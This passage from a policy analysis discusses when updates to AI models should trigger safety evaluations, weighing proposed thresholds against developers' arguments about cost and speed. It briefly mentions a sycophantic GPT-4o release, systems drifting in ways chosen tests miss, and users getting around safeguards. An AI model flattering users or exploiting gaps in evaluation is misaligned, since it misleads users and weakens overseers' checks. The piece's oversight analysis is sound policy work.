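The companies' policies handle accumulated changes better because they compare the new system with an earlier safety conclusion instead of the last update. But the company still decides when the difference is significant. If Heron gained 2% a week, it would improve by 29% to 67% between risk reports on Anthropic's schedule of one every three to six months.

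The three triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose are more specific. A large change in capability or in how often the model refuses requests would require a full evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt or the reasoning budget would require a public record. They give their thresholds only as illustrations, and warn that companies could optimise for the chosen tests while their systems drift in ways those tests don't measure. The capability trigger would have to compare each update with the last evaluated version, or Heron could go through all twenty updates without an evaluation.

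### The developers' case against reviewing every update

Developers have good reasons to oppose a full review of every update. Most updates are minor, and frequent reports can take safety staff away from more useful work. METR usually takes a week or two to evaluate a new model's time horizon, so a product with weekly updates might have a new version before the evaluation is finished. Anthropic has already lengthened its own testing interval to avoid rushed tests.

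A mandatory review could also delay repairs. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within three days of completing the faulty release, and a rule requiring a full evaluation first would have left users with the sycophantic version for longer. Companies also need to act quickly when somebody finds a way around a model's safeguards.

These arguments are stronger against a full review than against a brief one. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations for every change to that product's system prompt, and to gradually releasing any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. A rule could require automated tests of this kind for every update, and a full review only when the total change since the last full review passes a limit. It could let companies test urgent fixes after releasing them, and exempt a return to a version that has already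 passed review.
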